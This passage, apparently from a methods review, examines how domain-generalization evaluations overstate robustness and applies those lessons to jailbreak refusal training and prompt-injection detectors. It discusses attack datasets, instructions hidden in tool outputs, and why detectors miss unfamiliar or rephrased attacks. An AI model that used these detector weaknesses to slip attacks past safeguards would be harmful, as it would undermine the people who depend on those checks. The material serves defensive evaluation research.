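In the original experiments, IRM reached 66.9% on the reversed domain, almost 50 points more than ordinary training. According to *Fishr* (2021), the settings came from a random search over 50 trials, which chose a λ of about 91,257, applied after 190 warm-up steps. Kamath and colleagues add that Arjovsky and colleagues picked the IRM network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test domains, but set the hyperparameters for ordinary training arbitrarily. The gap therefore reflects the penalty, access to the test domain, and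 a search that only IRM received.

### What the averages hide

DomainBed gave ordinary training and IRM the same hyperparameter search and held out each of the three domains in turn. The table lists accuracy for ordinary training first, then for IRM.

| Hidden domain | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches in 90% | 72.7 / 72.0 | 46.0 / 49.3 | 72.3 / 72.7 |
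| Colour matches in 80% | 73.2 / 73.2 | 46.6 / 49.5 | 73.1 / 72.8 |
| Colour matches in 10% | 10.0 / 10.1 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 30.0 / 65.2 |
| Average | 52.0 / 51.8 | 34.2 / 36.3 | 58.5 / 70.2 |

Under training-domain validation, both methods did almost as well as possible on two domains and failed almost completely on the third, so their average of 52%, though close to chance, doesn't mean they were guessing. When the reversed domain is one of the training domains, it cancels out the colour cue in the pooled data. Predicting from colour then gives at most 55% accuracy on validation, so ordinary training learns shape without any penalty term. Only the third row tests what IRM was designed for.

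In that row, IRM's accuracy rises from 10.1% to 65.2% when the model is selected on the test domain instead of the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied both selection rules to the same 20 trained models. The search had produced a network that mostly ignored colour, but training-domain validation did not select it. Kamath and colleagues found the same thing when they ran both methods 100 times with random settings. IRM usually had a clearly lower loss on the reversed domain, but selection on the training domains would have picked a model that did worse there than one that always outputs zero.

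The oracle result is still evidence that the penalty can help. Ordinary training had the same number of settings and the same access to the test domain, and its best network scored 30.0%, worse than guessing. So IRM can produce a model that ordinary training apparently can't, but a developer without data from the reversed domain can't identify that model by validation accuracy. The benefit also doesn't extend to real pictures. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 1.8 points less than ordinary training, even with oracle selection.

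Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation imitates the move to a new domain, but it fails here when the reversed domain is hidden, because colour predicts the label in both remaining domains. A network that learns colour from one does well on the other, so a colour model again averages 85% accuracy and a shape model 75%.

When the reversed domain is one of the two training domains, each trial network learns from a single domain in which colour is the better cue. It is then evaluated on a domain where colour has the opposite relationship to the label, and its accuracy falls to 10% or 20%, compared with 50% for a network that has learned nothing. The search therefore probably favours settings under which the network hardly learns, which would explain the final scores of just under 50%.

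The first kind of failure could also happen in refusal training. Suppose every known attack family produces unusually long prompts, and the model learns to refuse long prompts rather than harmful ones. A developer who holds out one family at a time for testing will not discover this, because the attacks in each held-out family are also long.

### Better selection without test-domain data

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) try to repair validation in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*. They train a network to predict a picture's domain from the picture and its label. On Colored MNIST, the features that help with this task are mostly about colour. They then match each validation picture with one that has similar features but the opposite label. Colour no longer predicts the label in the resulting set, so a model that relies on colour scores about 50% and one that relies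 on shape scores about 75%. With the same balancing applied to the training batches, ordinary training averaged 71.2% over the three domains and 69.7% on the reversed one. That is better than IRM achieved with oracle selection.

The failure of ordinary validation on Colored MNIST is therefore avoidable, but the repair assumes that the harmful cue is the one that differs between the training domains, which is true of this dataset. If colour had matched the label in 85% of cases in both training domains, neither this method nor IRM could have identified colour as the unreliable cue. Everyone who works on the dataset also knows that colour is the cue to ignore, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against building too much prior knowledge into methods for either digit dataset.

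A more general attempt had little success on real pictures. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) developed a selection rule on two datasets and tested it unchanged on two others. The rule takes the 16 of 64 settings that score best on ordinary validation, then picks the one with the best score on left-out training domains after a deduction for uneven performance. Over 14 hidden domains, it did better than ordinary validation on five and worse on nine. Its average gain was 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. All 14 selected settings had looked more robust on the training domains than the ones they replaced.

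The interval is wide enough to include a useful gain, and Zaveri tested only one network with short training runs. Still, looking more robust on the available domains was a poor predictor of doing better on a new one.

### The theoretical criticism of IRM

The method might still fail even with a perfect way of choosing λ. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which every example has invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, and environmental features, whose relation to the label changes from domain to domain. The paper assumes unlimited data from each training domain to rule out sampling error.

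If the observed data are a linear function of these features and the representation is also linear, IRM finds the ideal model when there are more training domains than environmental features. With fewer domains it fails, because for some weighted combination of environmental features, the same classifier is best in all the training domains. The weights solve a system with one equation per domain and one unknown per feature, which is possible when there are at least as many features as domains. This combination meets IRM's condition and lowers the training loss, so a model that uses it scores better on the objective, even though the combination's relation to the label will generally not hold in a new domain.

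By this count, Colored MNIST is an easy case, with two training domains and one misleading feature. Real pictures have far more misleading features than any benchmark has domains, and prompts presumably have far more than there are attack families to train on.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a model can exist that relies only on invariant features for inputs close to the training data and on all features elsewhere. It differs from the ideal model on a tiny share of the training examples, and its penalty is close to zero. But on a domain far enough from the training domains, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model for almost every input. If the environmental features' correlation with the label is reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero.

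This proves that such a model exists, but not that training will produce it. The 65.2% on the reversed domain shows that training can do better, at least when the training data contains every combination of colour and digit and only the proportions change. A novel attack may resemble the training data much less.

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, in the gap between the full objective and its practical penalty. They lowered the label noise to 10% and made colour match the label in 80% of cases in one training domain and 75% in the other. With unlimited data and a very large λ, the practical version then relies on colour more than ordinary training does. Its loss on the reversed domain is 0.38, against 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the full objective. In experiments with real networks, the practical version and ordinary training performed about equally.

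### The best of 20 settings

On Colored MNIST, the test domain supplied real information, because it revealed that colour was unreliable. Choosing on the test domain also raises the reported score when there is nothing to learn from it. Suppose a developer tries *n* settings that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of μ. Each measured score varies around μ because of random initial weights and a limited number of test examples. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected value of the best one is

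$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le n}s_i\Big]=\mu+c_n\,\sigma$$

where $c_n$ depends only on the number of settings. For 20 settings it is 1.87. If σ is 2 points, the best of the 20 will look about 3.7 points better than it is.

| Settings tried | $c_n$ | Expected exaggeration when σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |

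A spread of 2 points is realistic. Zaveri retrained the same settings with different random seeds and found typical standard deviations of 2.25 points on Terra Incognita and 1.17 on SVIRO, a set of simulated car interiors. An exaggeration of 3.7 points is larger than SWAD's 2.7-point lead over a properly rerun baseline.

The exaggeration largely cancels out of a comparison if the baseline gets an equally thorough search. Testing the chosen model on fresh examples from the same domain corrects for a lucky test sample, but not for a training run that happened to suit that domain. There is little reason to expect that luck to carry over to another domain.

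The effect is often smaller in practice than in this calculation, because large test sets reduce the spread and different settings produce similar errors. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* measured how much oracle selection raised scores on DomainNet and on NICO++, a set of photographs whose domains include different backgrounds. The gain was between 0.07 and 1.26 points when each hidden domain had its own setting. It fell to between 0.04 and 0.72 points when one setting was used for three hidden domains, since a setting is less likely to score well by chance on all three.

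Jailbreak tests are often smaller than image tests, which makes the problem worse. If 20 equally good versions of a defence each have a true attack success rate of 10%, and each is tested on a different sample of 100 harmful requests, the lowest measured rate will be about 5% on average. A paper that reported only that result could claim to have halved the attack success rate when nothing had improved. If all 20 versions are tested on the same requests, their scores will vary less and the exaggeration will be smaller.

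### Where a defence study makes the same choice

A researcher can hold an attack family out of training and still use it to choose the model. Each decision in the table is a form of model selection.

| Decision | How the held-out attacks can influence it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The researcher saves the model at several stages of training and keeps the one that best resists the held-out attacks. |
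| Penalty weight | The researcher adjusts λ until the held-out attack success rate falls. |
| Layer | For a defence that reads or changes the model's internal features, the researcher tries several layers and reports the best. |
| Threshold | The researcher looks at a detector's scores on the held-out attacks before deciding which scores should block a prompt. |
| System prompt | The researcher reads the successful attacks and then rewrites the standing instructions that precede every conversation. |
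| Judge prompt | The researcher changes the instructions to the grading model after seeing which answers it counted as harmful. |

These choices multiply. Five checkpoints and four penalty weights already make 20 combinations, and many researchers would not think of them as a search.

The choice of layer can matter a lot. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested methods for removing shortcuts from image classifiers, including one that classifies hair colour in pictures of celebrities. For that classifier, layer 1 looked best on the validation data, but layer 6 did best on the test. The validation data contained only two examples of the rarest group, so a large search could easily find a model that classified both correctly by chance. A defence researcher with few examples of an attack family has a similar problem, and will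 be tempted to use the test attacks to choose the layer.

Changing the judge prompt, unlike changing the other five, alters the measurement but not the model. It can be reasonable to correct a judge that counts refusals as harmful answers. But the researcher should then rescore every method, including the baseline, with the new prompt, and preferably find the judge's errors on attacks outside the final test.

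The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts it as leakage, even without an automated search, when a researcher chooses hyperparameters after looking at examples from the hidden domain or to raise a published benchmark score. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* adds that researchers can use test data to narrow the range of settings before the official search begins. A defence study would do the equivalent if it copied a penalty weight from an earlier paper that had tuned it on the same attacks. The new study might then benefit from the earlier leak even if it followed a strict protocol.

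### When oracle selection is worth reporting

Oracle selection helps to show whether a result was poor because training never produced a good model or because the selection rule failed to pick it. On the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, IRM's problem was mostly selection. On Terra Incognita, oracle selection raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 47.2% to 52.7%, which suggests that a better selection rule could improve results there. On DomainNet it added only 0.4 points, so better selection among the same models would have gained very little.

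A low attack success rate under oracle selection would show that a jailbreak defence has a suitable setting, which may justify further work on how to find it. It would not show how well the defence handles unseen attacks. Papers should state the selection method next to the attack success rate so that readers can tell which of these the result measures.

Limiting access to the test data matters as much as the label, because the exaggeration grows with every look. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that even with DomainBed's limit of one look per setting, the score can be too high, because the choice uses the test domain, or too low, because 20 settings may not include a good one. They also mention an alternative from differential privacy, adding random noise to each test score before the researcher sees it, which makes small lucky differences harder to exploit.

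A defence study could adopt the same rules with little extra work by stating how many versions it tried on the held-out attacks and allowing the baseline the same number of tries. If it also kept one attack family out of both training and selection, and tested only the chosen model on it, selection would not inflate that score.

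## Image benchmarks whose test styles were already in the pretraining data

DomainBed keeps the hidden domain out of fine-tuning, but the networks it uses for real pictures were pretrained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. When photographs are the hidden domain, the network has already trained on many of them. The problem has grown because many newer methods start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. A collection of that size includes sketches, cartoons, paintings and clip art, so it probably covers every style in PACS and DomainNet.

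This overlap leaks information about the test domain into the model through its starting weights. The leak can occur even when a researcher follows DomainBed's rules on data and model selection exactly. Removing copies of the test pictures from the pretraining data doesn't prevent it, because other pictures in the same style remain.

### CLIP without drawings and paintings

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of CLIP's accuracy on renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and similar images, depends on having trained on such images. An earlier study had trained CLIP on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, after removing pictures that closely resembled the test sets. CLIP still did well, but around 11 million renditions remained in the training set.

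This time they removed the whole style from the pretraining data. They started with about 200 million LAION images, with near-duplicates already removed, and labelled 19,000 by hand. They counted an image as natural if it kept fine surface texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, and put mixed and unclear cases in a third category. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images accepted into each class belonged there. They kept the 57 million images classified as natural and the 16 million classified as renditions, and discarded the rest.

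They then trained a small version of CLIP from scratch on several datasets of 57 million images. They also cleaned the ImageNet and DomainNet test sets, some of which contained many pictures in the wrong style. The table gives percentage accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
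| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

The first and third rows make the cleanest comparison. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point and more than doubled accuracy on renditions. Both models were trained on the same amount of data, so that can't explain the difference. On most rendition tests, a model trained only on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on a random sample, and this ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images.

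Some generalization did occur. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The figure may slightly overstate how well a model that has never seen a rendition would do. If 2% of the 57 million images labelled natural were mislabelled, that would be more than a million images, some of them renditions.

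### Scores on well-learned and poorly learned pictures

Few researchers can afford to retrain CLIP. In their study of large-scale pretraining, Teterwak and colleagues instead sorted DomainBed's test pictures by how well CLIP had already learned them. CLIP has an image encoder $f_I$ and a text encoder $f_T$, which turn a picture *I* and a text *T* into lists of numbers that can be compared. The alignment score is the cosine similarity between a picture and the text of its correct label, such as "a photo of a dog":

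$$\text{alignment}(I,T)=\frac{\langle f_I(I),\,f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}$$

Their alignment hypothesis is that a model will do well on a hidden domain after fine-tuning if and only if this score was high before fine-tuning. On five DomainBed datasets, accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from almost zero for the lowest scores to almost perfect for the highest. The similarity between each test picture and its closest match in LAION predicted accuracy only weakly. Apparently, including a similar picture in pretraining isn't enough if the model hasn't learned to connect it with the right label.

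Teterwak and colleagues discarded pictures scoring below 0.15, many of which were mislabelled, and those above 0.4, which often had the label written in the image. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy began to rise noticeably, into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" parts. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on each part.

| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
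| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary training | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Ordinary training that includes the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP, had the best overall score on the undivided datasets but only tied with a combination of older methods on the out-of-pretraining part. This ranking is less well controlled than DomainBed's because each method used the settings its inventors recommended rather than settings found through an equal search.

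The names of the two parts also imply more than the score can show, because it measures how well CLIP matches a picture to its label, not whether CLIP trained on anything similar. Pictures in which the object is small tend to score low. The out-of-pretraining pictures are harder even for a model that has trained on their domain, as the last row of the table shows. But this difficulty doesn't fully explain CLIPood's results, since it trails that model by 6.3 points on the first part and 18.7 on the second.

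Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining and don't learn new features that generalize. Their results support a milder version of this claim. Results on Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset, differ greatly from those on the other four. Without it, CLIPood improves on the original CLIP model by only about 0.5 points on the in-pretraining part, where the high scores come almost entirely from pretraining. It improves by 7.4 points on the out-of-pretraining part, so fine-tuning seems to teach the model something there.

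### Changing the starting weights

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* proposes starting from weights that contain less information about the test. Its evidence comes from comparing two ways of adapting a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet pictures, which are training the whole network and training only the final layer, with the pretrained features left unchanged. With PACS sketches as the hidden domain, training the whole network scored 77.1%, against 45.9% for training only the final layer. With photographs hidden, training only the final layer scored 97.7%, against 97.4% for the whole network, so the network needed very little from the training domains to recognise photographs.

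The paper recommends starting from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels, and testing each model on several hidden domains. Under the new protocol, Fishr fell from third to eighth of ten methods with a ResNet-50, and RSC, whose published PACS score DomainBed had failed to reproduce, rose from seventh to second. SWAD stayed first, 3.3 points ahead of ordinary training.

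It isn't clear how much of this reshuffling is due to pretraining. The old ranking used published scores, the new one used a smaller hyperparameter search, and many methods are within a point of each other. Self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet also removes only the labels, so the network is still trained on the photographs. Starting from random weights would avoid this, but most standard datasets are too small to train a network from scratch.

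Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make an existing CLIP model forget a domain, a process called unlearning. They trained the image encoder until a classifier could not tell DomainNet pictures from random noise, and continued ordinary training on 595,000 captioned pictures to preserve the model's other abilities. The table compares the unlearned model with one that had only the ordinary training.

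| Test data | Ordinary training only | With unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Average of 33 other datasets | 49.7 | 45.5 |

Unlearning is only a rough substitute for retraining. It lowered accuracy on datasets it did not target, and the unlearned model's 0.3% accuracy on quick drawings is no better than guessing among 345 classes. A model that had never seen a quick drawing might well do better than one trained to treat them as noise.

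Son and colleagues then fine-tuned the altered model on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic depictions of ImageNet objects. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 52.6%, CLIPood 45.8% and MIRO 33.2%. Staying close to the pretrained weights may stop helping when those weights no longer cover the test domain. However, CLIPood and MIRO used a different final classifier in this comparison, which could explain part of the drop.

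The paper's proposed method, CLIP-DCA, scored 62.2%, but it also trained on the captioned pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same pictures reached 57.5%, which cuts CLIP-DCA's lead from 9.6 points to 4.7. CLIP-DCA also learns from generated images in 512 styles, such as pixel art. Some of these images probably resemble the pictures in ImageNet-R, so they may have reintroduced the test domain into training.

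### Whether the model works and whether the method generalizes

One could reply that broad pretraining is a good way to make a model robust. Someone who needs to classify sketches has no reason to mind that the model has seen sketches before. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, adding renditions to the training data helped far more than any specialised method in DomainBed did, with almost no loss of accuracy on natural images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* accepts this point and recommends the strongest pretrained weights available to anyone who only wants the best test performance.

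The reply addresses whether a deployed model works on a particular domain, but not whether the training method would carry over to a domain absent from all the training data. Any claim about novel attacks depends on whether the method would carry over, and high accuracy on familiar styles is little evidence that it would.

### Jailbreaks the model may have seen before

*Do Anything Now* (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 14 sources between December 2022 and December 2023, and described how the prompts moved from online communities to websites that compile them. A model may therefore have seen a jailbreak template in pretraining even if its fine-tuning set doesn't include it.

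Earlier safety training may also have exposed a model to the attacks it is tested on. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used the public safety data from Tülu 3, an open recipe for training assistants. Those data include jailbreaks collected from real users, and some of them also appeared in the benchmarks the researchers planned to use, so they removed the overlapping prompts before testing. Researchers who fine-tune a finished chat model often can't do this, because its developer hasn't published the safety data. They can be sure only that a held-out attack family was absent from the last round of training.

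Some evidence suggests that pretraining affects behaviour even after safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models pretrained on positive discussion of AI stayed better aligned than the baseline after identical later training. Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to small models pretrained on 25 different datasets. The choice of dataset accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded (95% interval 12% to 70%). Neither result isolates the effect of pretraining on text about jailbreaks, but both are a reason to compare kinds of refusal training on the same pretrained model.

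### What would show that an attack is new

Searching the training data for the exact template is a weak test. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that matched benchmark problems in content but not in wording. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Standard filters look mostly for shared strings of text, and all the filters they tested, combined, removed only 0.6% of the MBPP matches and 11% of the CodeForces matches.

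Such matches can raise scores. Fine-tuning on data that included reworded reasoning puzzles at a realistic rate of 4 in 10,000 raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points on other puzzles from the same set. These experiments didn't include jailbreaks, but a paraphrased jailbreak template would get past the same filters. A convincing search would have to look for the attack technique as well as the wording, in both the pretraining data and all the safety data.

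Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data. Some methods try to detect contamination from the model's behaviour instead, but *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning hides traces of earlier contamination. Since developers commonly use reinforcement learning in safety training, finding no contamination with such a method wouldn't establish that an attack is new to the model.

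Dates are more useful, because a model can't have memorised an attack from public sources if the attack first became public after the developer had finished collecting data for every stage of training. But a recent prompt may still use an old technique. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, found a comparable problem in forecasting models, which they tested only on data recorded after the models' release. The pretrained models had their largest advantage on visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best had 28% less error than the best classical method. One model family, TimesFM, was pretrained mostly on earlier Wikipedia traffic, and its lead over a rival was also larger on Wikipedia than elsewhere. TimesFM may just be suited to Wikipedia's sudden bursts of traffic, but the result is also what one would expect if models keep an advantage in familiar domains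 even when the test data is new.

Repeating the LAION experiment with text would provide the most direct evidence. A developer could train two small language models of the same size, one with an attack family and all discussion of it removed from the pretraining and safety data, and one with that material left in. If both received the same refusal training on other families, the difference in the removed family's attack success rate would show how much the apparent generalization had depended on earlier exposure. Small models may not behave like large ones, and the filter would miss some paraphrases, but the comparison would separate generalization from earlier exposure, which an ordinary held-out test can't do.

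A much easier check is to run the held-out attacks on the model both before and after the new safety training. Teterwak and colleagues found that CLIP scored 79.0% on the in-pretraining pictures before any fine-tuning, so most of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on those pictures did not come from fine-tuning. If a language model already refuses most of the held-out attacks, its later refusals are weak evidence of what the new training added, even if nobody can establish where the model first learned to refuse them.

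## Prompt-attack detectors tested on datasets left out of training

DomainBed's test needs only a set of domains to leave out in turn, so it also works for prompts if each dataset of prompts counts as a domain. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies this test to detectors, which are classifiers that flag malicious prompts before a language model acts on them. Published detectors often have near-perfect scores, but usually on new prompts from the same datasets they were trained on. Fomin reproduced such scores, then measured how far they fell on datasets left out of training.

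### The detector and the datasets

When a language model reads a prompt, each layer of the network represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Fomin's main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and took the 4,096 activations of its last layer at the end of the user's message. If *h* is this list, the probe computes

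$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

and flags the prompt as malicious when *p* exceeds 0.5. Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, so the language model itself doesn't change. This is essentially ordinary training, with a standard penalty on large weights and equal total weight for malicious and benign prompts.

The 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are malicious. Only some of the attacks are jailbreaks.

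| Kind of prompt | Main datasets | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | AdvBench, HarmBench | Requests for restricted content |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui | Role-play and other manipulation, some of it multilingual |
| Indirect prompt injection | BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails, documents or tool outputs that the model processes for a user |
| Extraction | Mosscap | Attempts to make the model reveal a password |
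| Mixed | Jayavibhav, Qualifire, SafeGuard, Deepset | Several kinds of attack alongside harmless prompts |
| Benign | Enron, OpenOrca, Dolly and two others | Company emails and ordinary instructions |

Fomin merged one set of 114 prompts into Mosscap, which left 17 datasets for the main test. Six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign prompts, and six contain both.

Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the prompts from all 17 datasets and splits them into five parts. It trains on four parts and tests on the fifth, repeating until each part has been the test set, so every dataset supplies both training and test prompts. The leave-one-dataset-out test trains on 16 datasets and tests on the remaining one, repeating until each dataset has been left out.

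The main measure is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### How far the scores fell

| Language model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
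| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of pairs in which the benign prompt outscored the malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. A partial test on Llama-3.3-70B gave a leave-one-dataset-out AUC of 0.910, so a much larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem. The two scores in the smallest model's row suggest that its gap should be 16.9 points.

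Six datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on new prompts from a dataset it had trained on with its accuracy when that whole dataset was left out of training. Because the two columns use different samples from each dataset, small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Accuracy when in training (%) | Accuracy when left out (%) | Gap in points |
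|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

Half of Jayavibhav's prompts are malicious, so an accuracy of 69.1% is less than 20 points better than random guessing. The ordinary test scores did not predict which datasets would be hard when left out of training. SafeGuard and Qualifire looked about equally easy on the ordinary tests, but they differed in difficulty when Fomin left them out.

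The probe did worst on HarmBench, where it detected 42.8% of the harmful requests, compared with 90.8% in AdvBench, a dataset of the same general kind. Results also depended on the language model in ways that would be hard to predict. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

The HarmBench figure depends partly on the fixed threshold of 0.5. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), a later study of a similar probe on the same model, reports an AUC of about 0.81 for HarmBench against a shared pool of benign prompts. So the probe ranks most HarmBench requests above most benign prompts, even though it scores many of those requests below 0.5. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of benign prompts, the later probe caught 24.2% of HarmBench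 requests.

The labels may be another problem. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) audited HarmBench by hand in *Beyond AUROC* and found that its labels did not reliably track actionable harm. Some of the prompts the probe missed may therefore not be very dangerous. But LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 97.4% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench combined, with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, so most of the prompts in these datasets are recognisable as harmful. Meta trained LlamaGuard specifically for such requests, so its score does not measure performance on unfamiliar data.

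The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 for Jayavibhav, so no single threshold would have suited every dataset. A developer can't determine the best threshold for attacks that don't exist yet. A threshold can also transfer poorly between sets of harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set a linear probe's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On Llama-2, the same threshold flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users.

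### How a prompt's source reveals its label

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so a probe that recognises which of these datasets a prompt came from can classify it correctly. For example, all of Mosscap's roughly 10,000 prompts are attacks, and all come with the same system prompt, which tells the model to protect a password. A probe could classify them all correctly by recognising the system prompt, without learning anything about how people try to extract passwords.

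Such a shortcut could also explain the false alarms on Enron. The probe accepted 99.2% of these ordinary company emails when other Enron emails were in its training data, but only 82.6% when none were. Without Enron, many of the emails left in the training data come from BIPIA and LLMail, where nearly all emails contain an attack, so the probe may have learned to treat emails as attacks.

To measure how recognisable the datasets are, Fomin trained another linear classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from. Its accuracy was 89.1% using the last layer's activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts one layer's activations into a much longer list of features, here 131,072, of which only about 47 are active at a time.

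This proves that the information is available, but the detector may not use it. Datasets also differ in ways that a good detector should notice, such as the kind of attack they contain. Single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation, since the average gap on five of the mixed datasets was 12.5 points. In a mixed dataset, the source alone doesn't reveal the label, but other patterns may hold only in that dataset, such as the writing style of its malicious examples.

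Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly what probes learn. Their probes were also more than 98% accurate on familiar datasets. When they trained a Llama-3.1-8B probe on one malicious and one benign dataset, it detected 29.0% or 7.5% of HarmBench, depending on the malicious dataset. Fomin's 42.8% came from a probe trained on 16 datasets, so more varied training data may help, although the two probes also differed in other ways.

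Wang and colleagues then trained probes on HarmBench itself and had GPT-4o rewrite its prompts so that each kept its grammatical structure but asked for something harmless. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified only 21.0% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 98.0%. The probe had therefore relied heavily on how people phrase harmful requests. The test is harsh because the probe had been trained on nearly identical sentences with the opposite label, but a detector that tracked what the prompts requested should have passed it.

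Detectors that read text instead of activations have the same problem. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen released detectors for prompt injection, with each threshold set to flag 1% of benign inputs. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not the particular attacks in the test.

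Liu also found that PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the outputs of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack's text apparently didn't help PIGuard detect it once the surrounding input looked different.

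A detector from Horizon-Labs did best on both of Liu's agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% of the attacks in one and all of them in the other. Liu searched five of the detector's training sources and found none of the benchmarks' attacks, but the sources did contain agent-style inputs with planted instructions. Detectors can thus do well on new attacks when the form of the input is familiar. A refusal-training study that holds out an attack's wording but keeps its format may be testing only this easier kind of generalization.

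### The retention metric

Fomin also looked for the individual features that depend on a particular dataset. This analysis used a probe trained on the sparse autoencoder's features, because researchers hope that each of these corresponds to one recognisable concept. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature *j* when the probe trains on every dataset, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset *i* is missing. The feature's retention is

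$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

or the smallest fraction of its weight that remains after the removal of any one dataset. Here is an invented example with three datasets.

| Feature | Weight with all datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand to ignore earlier rules | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Layout of an email | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.10 |

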